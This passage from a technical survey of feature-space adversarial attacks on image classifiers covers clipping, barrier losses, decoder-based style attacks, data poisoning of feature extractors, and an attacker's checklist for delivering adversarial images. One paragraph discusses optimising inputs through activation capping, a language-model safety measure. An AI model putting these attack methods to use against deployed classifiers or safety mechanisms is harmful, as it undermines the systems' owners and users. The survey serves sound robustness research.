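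$$\log \lVert \{ f_i(x')_j : f_i(x)_j < C_i \} \rVert_2 - \log \lVert \{ f_i(x')_j : f_i(x)_j > C_i \} \rVert_2$$

where C_i is the mean at the position of feature j. The attack adds up this quantity over all the network's nonlinear layers. There is no target vector that could turn out to be unreachable, only a preference about which features grow and which shrink.

With pixel changes of at most 4, the attack changed the label that PNASNet-Large gave to 99.0% of test images, compared with 92.6% for the best version of PGD. PGD did slightly better on VGG-16, an older and simpler network, with 99.9% against 97.8%.

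***LAFEAT***, by Yu, Gao and Xu, uses a learned attack objective. The attacker freezes the original network and trains small extra classifiers, each predicting the label from one inner layer. The loss then combines an extra classifier's scores with the network's own. The extra classifiers sit on side branches and send nothing back into the main path, so the features are still f(x′). The final test runs on the original network alone.

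LAFEAT reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the TRADES defence to 52.98%, only slightly below the 53.08% achieved by AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. LAFEAT needed at most about 6,000 forward passes per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. At the same computing budget, LAFEAT's largest advantage over AutoAttack on any of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences was 2.3 percentage points.

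Barrier losses, which penalise features as they approach a bound, also belong to this family as long as the optimiser changes only the input.

### What consistency leaves open

A consistent attack can fail to reach its target either because no allowed image has features any closer to it or because the optimiser stopped too early, and it is hard to tell which. In the toy network, x′ = 0.5 would succeed, but a search that stops at x′ = 0.45 fails, even if the attacker correctly reports the features of 0.45.

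Sabour and colleagues found that, on a Caffenet retrained to recognise photographic styles, their optimiser often stopped without getting close to the guide's features at FC7. They suspected that retraining had distorted this layer, so that distances there were no longer very meaningful, but they did not settle the question. If more iterations or new starting points reduce the distance further, the first search stopped early. Otherwise, the target may be unreachable.

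Consistency also doesn't make an image look natural. An attack that returns random noise together with that noise's features is perfectly consistent. In the attacks above, only the pixel bound preserves the image's appearance, and the bound varies. Inkawhich and colleagues allowed changes of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 18 on a scale from 0 to 255, while Sabour and colleagues mostly allowed 10 on that scale. For some handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues had to loosen the bound so far that traces of the guide became visible. Attacks that use a decoder try to get natural-looking images by generating them from the features.

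An adversarial image can also have unusual features. Sabour and colleagues compared their own adversarial images with ones made by Szegedy and colleagues' method, which optimises only for a wrong label. The features of the wrong-label images fitted in less well with those of nearby natural images, although both kinds of image are consistent.

### Checking the finished image

The guarantee covers the image that the optimiser held in memory. The image that reaches the classifier may be slightly different, so the attacker should check the delivered version:

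1. Round every pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255, and confirm that the image is still within the pixel bound.
2. Save the image in the format in which the attacker will deliver it, then reload the file. If the format is lossy, as JPEG is, check the bound again.
3. Apply the preprocessing that the deployed system uses, such as resizing, cropping and rescaling.
4. Run the unmodified network, with all attack code removed and with training-time behaviour such as dropout (randomly switching off neurons) disabled.
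5. Report the label and the features from this run, along with their distance from the features that the optimiser recorded.

Rounding to the nearest whole number changes each pixel value by at most 0.5. Even this small change can undo the attack if the optimiser stops as soon as the label changes, because the image may still be very close to the class boundary.

Rounding can also break the pixel bound. A limit of 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale is 17.85 on a 0-to-255 scale, so a pixel that has moved the full distance ends up 18 away from its original value after rounding. Rounding such pixels towards their original values avoids this.

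Preprocessing can weaken attacks more, so an attack's success on unprocessed images is a poor guide to its success on preprocessed ones. Ganeshan and colleagues tested their attack on Inception-ResNet-V2 behind several filters proposed as defences, with pixel changes of up to 16. The attack still fooled the network on 96.18% of images after JPEG compression, but on only 70.88% after a median filter and 55.72% after a method that smooths the image while keeping its edges. PGD aimed at the network's original prediction fooled it less often in all three cases (79.82%, 50.40% and 38.96%).

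Preprocessing belongs to the front part f because it happens between the delivered file and the chosen layer. If a service enlarges images from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 before classifying them, an attacker who optimises the enlarged version is adjusting 150,528 numbers that the service computes from only 3,072. Enlarging a small image can't produce most settings of those numbers, so the attacker may again find values that no input produces, even though the attack seems to change only pixels.

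Some systems add random changes to the image before classifying it. The features then differ from run to run, so the attacker has to repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and report how often the label is wrong.

Others can repeat the check only if they know the set-up. Papernot and colleagues ask users of their attack library to report its version number, the attacks they ran and all their parameter values, and enough about the preprocessing and the type of model to make results comparable. For an attack with a feature objective, the report should also name the exact layer and say whether the features come from before or after the ReLU. Publishing the image file lets others run it through the network and compare the features directly.

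## Keeping internal values within bounds: clipping, two-step optimisation and barrier losses

An attacker can limit how far the network's internal values move, rather than how much each pixel changes, and leave the pixels free. In Xu and colleagues' 2022 attack, D2B (Deep Distribution Bounded attack), the optimiser adjusts the pixels but must keep each neuron at a chosen layer near its value for the original image. There are several ways to enforce such a limit, and some of them produce internal values that the network doesn't compute for the finished image.

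### What the internal bound is for

Xu and colleagues assume that inner neurons represent content such as shapes and local patterns. If so, small changes in these neurons mean small changes in what the image shows, even if some pixels change a lot.

The table compares D2B with the basic iterative method on an adversarially trained ResNet152 (its training included adversarial examples). The basic iterative method may change each pixel by up to 4% of its range. D2B10 and D2B40 may cause up to 10% and 40% of the internal change that this pixel attack causes. The last column shows how far the most affected neuron moves within the distribution of its values over the training set, at each of three bounded layers.

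| Attack | Success | Total pixel change (Euclidean) | Largest change to one pixel | Largest internal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 58% | 14.49 | 0.04 | 0.65, 0.82, 0.89 |
| D2B10 | 61% | 6.65 | 0.11 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 |
| D2B40 | 97% | 21.84 | 0.22 | 0.26, 0.33, 0.35 |

D2B10 succeeds about as often as the pixel attack and changes the pixels less than half as much in total, but its largest change to a single pixel is nearly three times as big. To check whether the images still looked natural, Xu and colleagues showed online workers an original and its altered version for five seconds and asked which one looked unreal. Workers mistook the D2B40 image for the real one in 36% of comparisons, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The pixel attack reached a similar rate only when its bound was halved to 2%, and it then fooled the network on just 37%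 of images.

The choice of layer matters too. A neuron with a value of −5 before the ReLU outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if the attack raises the value to −0.1. A bound placed after the ReLU would not limit this change, so Xu and colleagues put the bound before it. They also tried separate bounds on the main path and the shortcut of a ResNet block, which together form a complete cut. With separate bounds, the sum of the two paths can move by 1 if each may move by 0.5, and the images looked worse than with one bound on the sum.

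### The quantile bound

The first version of the attack let each neuron's value change by up to a fixed share of its range. If a neuron's values ran from 0 to 1,000 over the training images, and the original image gave 500, a 10% bound allowed anything from 400 to 600. Xu and colleagues call this a min-max bound. It allows the same change everywhere in the range, although that change matters more from some starting values than from others. For one neuron in their ResNet, a change of 0.5 from a starting value of 1 moves past the values of many training images, while the same change from 4 moves past very few.

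D2B therefore measures movement in quantiles. Let C_i(v) be the fraction of training images for which neuron i has a value of at most v, and let C_i⁻¹ be the inverse, which turns a fraction back into a value. If the original value is y_i and the allowance is ε, the new value y_i′ must satisfy

$$C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(y_i)-\epsilon,\,0)\big)\ \le\ y_i'\ \le\ C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(y_i)+\epsilon,\,1)\big)$$

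Take a neuron whose values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an allowance of 10%.

- If the original value is 0, half of the training images lie below it. The new value may fall anywhere between the 40th and the 60th percentile, which is from −0.25 to 0.25.
- If the original value is 2, about 97.7% of the training images lie below it. The lower limit is the 87.7th percentile, or 1.16. The upper limit would be the 107.7th percentile, which the formula cuts to the 100th, and a normal distribution has no largest value. The neuron may therefore fall by 0.84 or rise without limit.

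The upper limit is often missing. With a 10% allowance, every neuron whose value is above its 90th percentile has no upper limit, and every neuron whose value is below its 10th has no lower limit. Together these make up 20% of neurons on average over the training images. D2B40 allows a quantile change of about 0.36 at the last of its three layers, so about 72% of the neurons there have a limit on one side only. If the attacker uses the recorded training values instead of a fitted normal curve, the most extreme value in the training set becomes the missing limit, but this limit is still loose.

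Xu and colleagues compared the quantile bound with the min-max bound, enforcing both by the same method. The quantile bound always scored better on SSIM, an automatic measure of how similar two images are. Human judges preferred the quantile bound when the allowance was above 20% of the pixel attack's internal change, but slightly preferred the min-max bound below that.

### Clipping

The obvious way to enforce a bound is to copy what pixel attacks do:

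1. Run the current image through the network up to the chosen layer.
2. Replace every value outside its bound with the nearest allowed value.
3. Pass the result through the rest of the network and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and update them.

Step 2 inserts the operation c described earlier, so the later layers receive c(f(x)) instead of f(x).

Clipping also zeroes the gradient through any neuron past its limit, because small changes to the neuron don't change its clipped value. The neuron therefore contributes nothing to the pixel update, and nothing pulls it back towards its bound. Neurons still within their bounds keep changing the pixels, which can push the clipped neuron further out.

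Suppose the input is a single number x that starts at 0 and can take any value, and f(x) = (3x, x). Both features must stay between −1 and 1. g outputs class B if they sum to more than 1.5, and otherwise outputs class A, the right answer. No attack can succeed within the bounds, because the first feature reaches its upper limit at x = 1/3, where the sum is only 4/3.

The clipping attack raises x, and at x = 1/3 the first feature reaches its limit. The second feature is only 0.33, and its gradient still points towards a larger x, so the attack continues until x = 1, where both clipped features are 1 and the gradient is zero. These features sum to 2, so the modified network outputs B. The original network computes (3, 1) for this input and also outputs B, so the misclassification is real, but the first feature has moved three times as far as the bound allows. An attacker who looks only at the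 clipped values would report an attack within the bounds, although none exists.

With a different g, the misclassification can also disappear. If g outputs B only for sums between 1.5 and 2, the modified network outputs B for x between 0.5 and 1. The original network outputs B for x between 0.375 and 0.5, so no input is misclassified by both networks.

Letting the gradient pass through the clip as if it weren't there would not solve the problem in the first example, because it would push the first feature further out, which is the direction that raises the loss. It does help to remove the clip at the end, recompute the features, and keep only the images for which every neuron is within its bound. The clip changes nothing for those images, so the attack is consistent, but there may be no such images.

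### Two-step optimisation

The Latent Attack is the direct feature attack by Kumari and colleagues described earlier. It inserts no operation into the network. One round goes as follows:

1. Compute the features of the current image.
2. Adjust the features directly for p steps, each along the sign of the gradient that raises the loss, and cut them back to the allowed region after each step.
3. Adjust the pixels for p steps to bring the network's features closer to the ones chosen in step 2, and cut the pixels back to their own bound after each step.
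4. Start the next round from the resulting image.

Two details of the published pseudo-code can cause implementation errors. The symbol for the back part of the network appears where the equations have the one for the front part. It is also unclear whether the allowed region for the features stays centred on the original image or moves to the current image in every round. If it moves, the permitted changes can add up over the rounds to more than the stated bound.

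Even with a fixed region, the bound applies only to the chosen features. If no image produces those features, the image fitted to them may have features outside the region.

In the example with f(x) = (3x, x), step 2 moves the features to the corner (1, 1), which is within the bounds and gives class B. Step 3 then minimises

$$(3x-1)^2 + (x-1)^2$$

and the minimum is at x = 0.4. The original network computes (1.2, 0.4) there. The sum is 1.6, so the output is B, but the first feature is 20% over its limit. The result also depends on how the attacker measures distance. If step 3 minimises |3x − 1| + |x − 1| instead, it ends at x = 1/3, where the features respect the bounds and the output is A.

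Kumari and colleagues aimed to fool the network within a limit on pixel changes, and the limit on internal values only helped the search. It therefore matters little if the image misses its feature target. They limited pixel changes to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits, and to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

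| Dataset | Latent Attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.78% | 92.52% (100 steps) |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% (10 steps) |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% (10 steps) |

The two attacks are about equally strong on the CIFAR datasets, and the Latent Attack is somewhat stronger on MNIST. This comparison uses the Latent Attack's results at its best layer for each dataset, which was always the first or second in Kumari and colleagues' numbering.

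Other attacks that first choose a direction in feature space and then optimise the image also fail to move the features exactly in that direction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, measured this for the Intermediate Level Attack on a VGG network. The final change in the features had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the intended direction (an angle of about 26 degrees). Smaller changes exactly along the intended direction raised the loss more than the attack's final change did.

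### The polynomial barrier

A barrier loss leaves the network unchanged and builds the bound into the attack's objective. Let low_i and high_i be the limits for neuron i. The penalty that Xu and colleagues add for this neuron is

$$L_i = k\left[\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i'-y_i)}{\mathrm{high}_i-y_i}+\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i-y_i')}{y_i-\mathrm{low}_i}\right]^{b}$$

The first fraction applies when the neuron's value has risen and the second when it has fallen, so at least one is always zero. The bracketed expression is r, the share of the allowed distance that the value has moved, and the penalty is k·rᵇ. Xu and colleagues chose k = 100,000 and b = 200 by experiment.

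| Share of the allowed distance (r) | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00007 |
| 0.99 | about 13,400 |
| 1.00 | 100,000 |
| 1.05 | about 1.7 billion |

A classification loss is usually in the single or low double digits. The penalty is negligible beside it at r = 0.90, reaches 1 at about r = 0.944 and far exceeds it at r = 0.99. A neuron can therefore use most of its allowed range with almost no penalty, but the penalty rises steeply near the limit.

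Near a bound, the gradient of the penalty changes the pixels to move the neuron's value away from it, whereas a clipped neuron has no influence on the pixels. In the example, the barrier attack stops slightly below x = 1/3, where the network still outputs A. The attack is right to fail, because no input within the bounds gives B.

The attack takes its features from the unmodified reference network, so it is consistent for any k and b, but the features can still exceed their bounds. D2B moves the pixels by a fixed amount along the sign of the gradient, so even a huge penalty affects only the direction of the step, and a single step can push a neuron from just inside its limit to outside it.

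Xu and colleagues considered three other penalties:

- The standard barrier in constrained optimisation uses a logarithm that becomes infinite at the limit and has no value beyond it. A pixel update can switch on a neuron that a ReLU had kept at zero and carry later values past their limits, which causes a numerical error.
- A penalty that is zero inside the bound and large outside gives no warning as a neuron approaches the limit.
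- A linear penalty that starts at 95% of the allowed distance was too weak. In their tests it converged more slowly and left more values out of bounds than the polynomial.

The polynomial can also cause numerical errors, because with these settings the penalty becomes too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic once a neuron is about 47% past its limit. When an error occurs, the attack returns to the last image within the bounds and continues with a smaller step.

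A penalty of the second kind can still be useful for other bounds. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits LPIPS, which uses a neural network's activations to measure how different two images look. One of its attacks uses projection to bring the image back within the bound, which is hard to do exactly because the set of allowed images has a complicated, non-convex shape. The other adds a penalty that is zero while the image is within the bound, multiplied by an adjustable weight. Both attacks optimise an image, so the LPIPS distance is always measured on an actual image.

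Keeping each neuron within its own limits does not constrain how neurons vary together. When the bounds came from VGG16, some of D2B's images had a checkerboard pattern, and Xu and colleagues suspected that treating neighbouring neurons separately caused it. They added a second penalty for each neuron whose quantile change differs from the average over the surrounding 3 × 3 positions, which removed most of the pattern.

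### The three methods compared

Xu and colleagues tested all three methods on the adversarially trained ResNet152, with bounds at a single layer. They used a min-max bound of 1% of each neuron's range over the training set, because the quantile bound would have made the methods harder to compare.

| Method | Images within all bounds | Average size | Consistent | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier | 97% | 91% | Yes | 25.8% |
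| Two-step optimisation | 0% | 204% | No | 21.9% |
| Clipping | 0% | 429% | No | 21.9% |

"Size" is the share of the allowed distance used by the neuron that moved furthest, averaged over the images. An image counts as out of bounds if even one neuron passes its limit, and the figures don't show how many did. The barrier's 91% is consistent with the shape of its penalty, which becomes significant at about that point.

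The two-step and clipping attacks never produced an image within the bounds, so filtering their results would have left nothing. The main text of the 2022 paper claims that the barrier's average size is an order of magnitude smaller, but the table shows that it is smaller by a factor of 2.2 compared with two-step optimisation and 4.7 compared with clipping. The distances are also small in absolute terms, because the bound is 1% of a neuron's range and 429% of the bound is about 4.3% of the range.

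The "consistent" column records whether the design guarantees consistency. Xu and colleagues did not measure a consistency gap, but a minimum can be calculated from the sizes. In the clipping attack, the later layers receive values at or within the limit, while the original network's most extreme neuron is at 429% of the allowed distance on average, so the average gap at that neuron is 329% of the allowed distance. For two-step optimisation, the gap is at least 104% if the chosen features stayed within the bounds around the original image.

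The success rates are harder to interpret because the barrier attack used a larger step, about 1.6 pixel levels compared with 0.66 for the other two, and there are no results for the other methods with the larger step. All three made 1,000 pixel updates, so even the smaller step could have moved a pixel across its whole range, but step size can still affect where an attack ends up. The larger step probably did not help the barrier attack stay within the bounds, since bigger steps make it easier to jump past a limit, but it may have helped the attack find misclassifications.

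Xu and colleagues define success as the percentage of samples that cause a misclassification, but they don't say which network misclassifies them. For clipping, it could be the original network or the one with the clip still in place. If it was the original, that network misclassified 21.9% of the images, though the internal changes were larger than the bound allowed. If the clip was still in place, the original network's error rate on these images is unknown. For two-step optimisation, the rate could refer to the finished image or to the features chosen in step 2.

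The success rates differ by only 3.9 percentage points, and the description of the test gives neither the number of images nor a margin of error. Judging from the rounding, the batch may have had just 32 images, since 31/32 is 96.9%, 7/32 is 21.9% and 8/31 is 25.8%, but much larger samples could produce the same figures. If there were 32 images, the barrier fooled the network on one more image than the other methods did.

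The test covered one network, one layer and one very tight bound. With a looser bound, the two-step attack might reach features within the limits more often, and clipping would affect fewer neurons. The example with two features gives a good theoretical reason to expect clipping and two-step optimisation to break internal bounds elsewhere too, but the violations could be much larger or smaller.

Xu and colleagues also infer from the larger internal changes that images from the other two methods look much less natural. Their human study compared attacks, reference networks and types of bound, but not ways of enforcing the same bound.

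Inconsistency undermines the claim that an attack stayed within its internal bound. This matters more for D2B, which relies on the bound to keep the image natural, than for the Latent Attack, whose results on MNIST and CIFAR depend only on the pixel limit and the network's final output.

### Inserted operations that do no harm

Li and colleagues insert an operation on purpose while they optimise. Their attack computes the loss from

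$$g\Big(f(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big(f(x') - f(x)\big)\Big)$$

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, the back part of the network receives only half of the change in the features. If half the change is already enough to cause a large loss, the full change may cause an even larger one, although g is nonlinear and doesn't guarantee this. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues kept between a tenth and half of the change.

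The reduced features lie on a straight line between f(x) and f(x′), and there may be no image that produces them. This is harmless because Li and colleagues make no claim about these features. They use them only to find x′, which they then test on other networks without the operation. Their attack outperformed the best earlier ones by 10.07% on average on ImageNet and by 3.88% on CIFAR-10. Clipping in a bounded attack would be equally harmless if the attacker made no claim about the bound and reported only how often the original network misclassified the images.

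An inserted operation can also be part of the system under attack. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes activation capping as a safety measure for language models. The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activations associated with its usual assistant persona. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains that capping sets a floor on how far the activations extend in this direction, raising only the values below it. The floor is the 25th percentile of the values in a calibration set, so capping would raise about a quarter of those values.

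The cap is mathematically a clip, but it is applied every time the capped model runs. The capped model therefore counts as the unmodified network, and an attacker who optimises an input through the cap works with values that the model really computes. A consistency gap can arise if the attacker optimises on a copy without the cap and reports that copy's activations.

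## Turning optimised features back into an input

An attacker who has optimised feature values directly still has to produce an image. In the two-step attack, the attacker adjusts pixels until the network's features are close to the chosen ones. Other attackers train a second network to convert features into an image, or use a network that they can run backwards. The resulting image rarely has exactly the chosen features, and sometimes the difference matters a great deal.

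### The style attack

The 2020 style attack of Xu and colleagues uses three networks. The encoder f, which is the first part of VGG-19, extracts features from an image. The decoder d turns features back into an image. The target model M is the classifier under attack, and it can be a different network from the encoder, such as a ResNet-50.

For ImageNet photographs, the encoder ends just after a ReLU in VGG's fourth block. With images of 224 by 224 pixels, this layer has 512 channels of 28 by 28 activations. The attack treats the pattern within a channel as content, and the channel's mean and standard deviation as style. It keeps the pattern and rescales the style:

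$$B^*_{i,c} = e^{\tau^{\sigma}_c}\,(B_{i,c}-\mu_c) + e^{\tau^{\mu}_c}\,\mu_c$$

Here B_{i,c} is the activation at position i in channel c, and μ_c is the channel's mean. The optimiser adjusts two τ values for each channel, or 1,024 in total, compared with 401,408 values if it could set every activation freely. Both factors must stay between 1/1.5 and 1.5 if any wrong label will do, or between 1/2 and 2 if the attacker wants a particular label.

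Even this narrow kind of change can produce activations outside the reachable set. Suppose a channel contains the activations 0, 0, 2 and 6, with a mean of 2. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.5 while keeping the mean fixed gives −1, −1, 2 and 8, and a ReLU never outputs −1. Every zero in an active channel becomes negative whenever the standard deviation grows by a larger factor than the mean.

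The decoder therefore has to find an image for features that may not have one. Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of images from the same class. They gave the first image's features the channel means and standard deviations of the second, decoded the result, and ran the decoded image through the encoder again. One of the two training losses, the content loss, is

$$\lVert f(d(B^*)) - B^* \rVert_2$$

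which is the consistency gap with respect to the encoder. The other compares the decoded image's channel means and standard deviations at several layers with those of the second image in the pair.

During an attack the encoder and decoder stay fixed, and each round goes like this:

1. Encode the original image and rescale its channels to get B*.
2. Decode B* into an image x′.
3. Run x′ through the target model and compute a loss that falls as the model moves towards a wrong label.
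4. Run x′ through the encoder and add the content loss.
5. Update the 1,024 numbers to reduce the total.

Step 3 uses the decoded image, so a successful attack is a real misclassification by the target model, even if the features have drifted far from B*. The result could still be misleading if the decoder damaged images so badly that the classifier would misclassify them without any attack. Xu and colleagues checked for this by decoding unaltered features. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers hardened against pixel attacks.

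| Classifier | Original images | Decoded, no attack | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), domain adaptation | 84.84% | 84.81% | 52.84% | 2.56% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD | 77.84% | 77.35% | 41.43% | 7.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97% | 84.01% | 54.02% | 8.64% |

Decoding alone lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the attack's changes cause nearly all the errors. The comparison with PGD is less informative, because the style attack makes much larger pixel changes. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, it changes images by an average Euclidean distance of 4.08, compared with 1.51 for PGD.

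### How far the features drift

Xu and colleagues' definition of a feature-space attack limits only the average gap. In symbols, for every permitted change a, with B^a = a(f(x)) and a tolerance δ₂, they require that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\ \lVert f(d(B^a)) - B^a \rVert_2 \le \delta_2$$

This condition is even weaker than an average usually is, because it fixes one change a and averages over images, while the attacker picks a different change for each image. Suppose that each of 1,000 images has a different change that decodes badly, with a gap of 10. Any single change then has an average gap of 0.01, so the condition holds with a tiny tolerance. But an attacker who happens to pick the bad change for each image gets a gap of 10 every time. Xu and colleagues recognise that some style changes decode poorly, so they keep the content loss in step 4, which discourages such changes but sets no limit.

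Their published distances allow a partial estimate of the drift. Before comparing an original image with its adversarial version, they subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation. This normalisation cancels the style change, so the intended features B* become identical to the original features. Any remaining distance between the original and the adversarial image is a departure from B*.

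For targeted attacks on a hardened ImageNet classifier, the remaining distance was 283, which is about 45% of the length of a normalised vector with 401,408 entries (about 634). Decoding unaltered features already gave a distance of 193, or 30%. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, where the encoder is shallower, the distance was about 24% of the vector's length with the attack and 14% without it. These distances leave out any errors in the means and standard deviations, which are also part of the full gap.

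The style attack thus works despite a substantial gap between the optimised features and those of the image produced from them. Its success rate needs no correction for this gap, but it would be wrong to claim that the adversarial image differs from the original only in channel means and standard deviations.

### When a gap is harmless

Sometimes an attacker wants to know in advance how much drift the attack can tolerate. Let h* be the optimised features and t the wrong label that g gives them. Define the margin at any feature value h as the score of t minus the highest score of any other label:

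$$\mathrm{margin}(h) = g_t(h) - \max_{j \neq t} g_j(h)$$

The network outputs t whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is m at h*, and that the margin function is L-Lipschitz, so that moving the features by a distance r changes it by at most L·r. For the final input x′, the margin then satisfies

$$\mathrm{margin}(f(x')) \ \ge\ m - L\,\lVert f(x') - h^* \rVert$$

The right-hand side is positive if the consistency gap is smaller than m/L. In that case the unmodified network is certain to output t.

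With m = 2 and L = 5, the label stays the same for any gap below 0.4. A gap of 0.3 leaves a margin of at least 0.5. With a gap of 0.5, the margin could be as low as −0.5, so the test gives no guarantee.

In the earlier two-feature example, g outputs class B if the features sum to more than 1.5. The attacker chose features that sum to 1.6, which leaves a margin of 0.1. A sum of two features has L = √2 ≈ 1.41, so the tolerable gap is about 0.07. The actual gap was 0.42, six times as much, and the network output A. The features had moved in the worst possible direction, straight back towards the class boundary.

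An attack can fail the test and still succeed. In the first toy network, f(x) = (x, 2x), the direct feature attack whose optimised features were (0.9, 0.8) had a margin of 0.3 and a tolerable gap of 0.21. Its actual gap was 0.45, but the network still gave the wrong label because most of the drift ran parallel to the boundary.

An attacker who already has x′ can run the network on it, so the test is more useful earlier, for deciding how accurate a decoder has to be or how far past the boundary to push the features. If L is 5 and the decoder usually leaves a gap of 0.6, the attacker should aim for a margin above 3. The average gap can help too. If every image can tolerate a gap of up to 0.4 and the average gap over the attacked images is 0.1, at most a quarter of them can exceed that limit.

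The difficulty is finding L. When g is a single linear layer, L is at most the length of the largest difference between the weight vectors of t and another label. For a deeper g, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually one so large that hardly any attack passes the test. The test also requires the target model to be g applied to f, so it can't be used on the style attack when the features come from VGG-19 and the target is a ResNet-50.

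### How much a poisoning attack loses on the way back

In the style attack, the optimiser can correct for the decoder's errors because it uses the decoded image in every round. An attack that finishes optimising the features before looking for images can't do this. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this weakens an attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*.

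Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. Here the victim trains only a linear classifier, using features that a fixed network f extracts from images. The attacker first picks weights that would make the classifier perform badly, then finds poisoned feature vectors that would lead training to those weights, and finally looks for images with those features.

For the last stage, Lu and colleagues tried a trained decoder and a direct search over pixels. The search minimises

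$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x') - h^* \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2$$

where x is a clean training image and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. They started each search from the training image whose features were already closest to the target, which made the search faster and more accurate.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after the attacker adds 1,500 poisoned examples to 50,000 clean ones. The last column compares each accuracy drop with the drop from injecting the features directly, which a real attacker could not do.

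| Poison | Pixel values | Accuracy | Drop (points) | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.71% | – | – |
| Features injected directly | – | 53.10% | 36.6 | 100% |
| Images from the decoder | normal range | 85.49% | 4.2 | 12% |
| Pixel search, β = 0.25 | normal range | 83.41% | 6.3 | 17% |
| Pixel search, β = 0.1 | up to 3 times normal | 77.24% | 12.5 | 34% |
| Pixel search, β = 0.05 | up to 5.5 times normal | 75.34% | 14.4 | 39% |

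The last two rows keep more of the effect only by using pixel values that no ordinary image file can hold. Images in the normal range lose at least 83% of the effect.

A second experiment gave almost the same figure. With a larger network trained on ImageNet, injected features lowered accuracy by 43.0 points and the pixel search with β = 0.25 lowered it by 21.5. But 181 of the 1,500 images had abnormally large pixel values. After Lu and colleagues removed them, the pixel search lowered accuracy by only 7.2 points, or 17% of the feature-space effect.

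A plain decoder produced blurry images, so Lu and colleagues added skip connections, which pass the clean image's early features directly to the decoder. This made the reconstructions excellent, but the decoder then relied mostly on the skip connections and largely ignored changes to the poisoned features. It therefore did badly at the attack, and the squared distance between the intended features and the re-encoded ones was still about 150. An attacker needs a decoder that responds to the changed part of the features, and even near-perfect reconstruction of ordinary images does not guarantee that.

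The limits on the images are a more likely cause of the loss than the number of dimensions, since this network has only 512 features and 3,072 input numbers. When Lu and colleagues optimised the poisoned images directly and let pixel values grow to about 100 times their normal size, accuracy fell by 29.5 points. With the limits in place, the same method lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. Optimising features first was still worthwhile, because the pixel search with β = 0.25 did more than twice as much damage as direct optimisation under similar limits. More poisoned images also help. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, the pixel search kept 55% of the feature-space effect and the decoder kept 46%.

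### Searching over pixels, and robust networks

Other researchers have had much less trouble matching features by searching over pixels. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, changed one photograph until its features at the layer before the output were close to those of an unrelated photograph. This worked consistently with ordinary classifiers, and the altered photograph looked almost the same as before.

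The targets may account for part of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues used the features of real photographs, which necessarily have a preimage, whereas Lu and colleagues used optimised vectors that may have none. The networks, training methods and image sizes also differed, so we can't tell from these two experiments how much reachability matters.

A pixel search can keep its result within the legal range by enforcing the limit as it constructs the image. *Mimic and Fool* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2019) does this in two ways. For some networks, it clips every pixel to the range 0 to 255 before computing the features. For others, the optimiser adjusts unrestricted numbers, which then pass through tanh, a smooth function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Both operations come before the network's input, and the attacker delivers their output as the image, so they create no consistency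 gap.

Chaturvedi and Garain altered one photograph of food to match the features of 1,000 other photographs in turn. One image-captioning system gave the altered photograph exactly the same caption as the photograph it was matched to 56.9% of the time, and another did so 50.3% of the time. Starting from a black image and running the search for longer raised these rates to 74.0% and 81.0%, but the resulting images looked like noise.

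With adversarially trained networks, however, Engstrom and colleagues could not bring one photograph's features close to those of a second by making only small changes to the first. When they allowed larger changes, the features did match, but the altered image now resembled the second photograph. Such a network makes it easier to recover an image from its features but harder to use that image in an attack. If an attacker chooses features typical of a cat and the search returns an image that looks like a cat, the label "cat" is correct, so the attack fails.

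Trained decoders also reconstruct images more accurately from the features of an adversarially trained network. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) compares identical decoders trained on the features of an ordinary VGG-16 and an adversarially trained one. Average reconstruction quality rose from 18.35 decibels with the ordinary network to 21.06 with the adversarially trained one, which corresponds to about 46% less squared pixel error. However, the adversarially trained network classified only 48.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary one. The features came from real images, so the experiment doesn't show how well the decoders handle features that an attacker has altered.

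### Networks that run backwards

An invertible network removes the need for a decoder or a search. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier from blocks with exact inverses. Each block splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes

$$(u, v) \ \mapsto\ (v,\ u + F(v))$$

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. (Some blocks also rearrange v, which is easy to undo.) Given the outputs p and q, the inputs are v = p and u = q − F(p). F itself can discard information, because both directions run it forwards.

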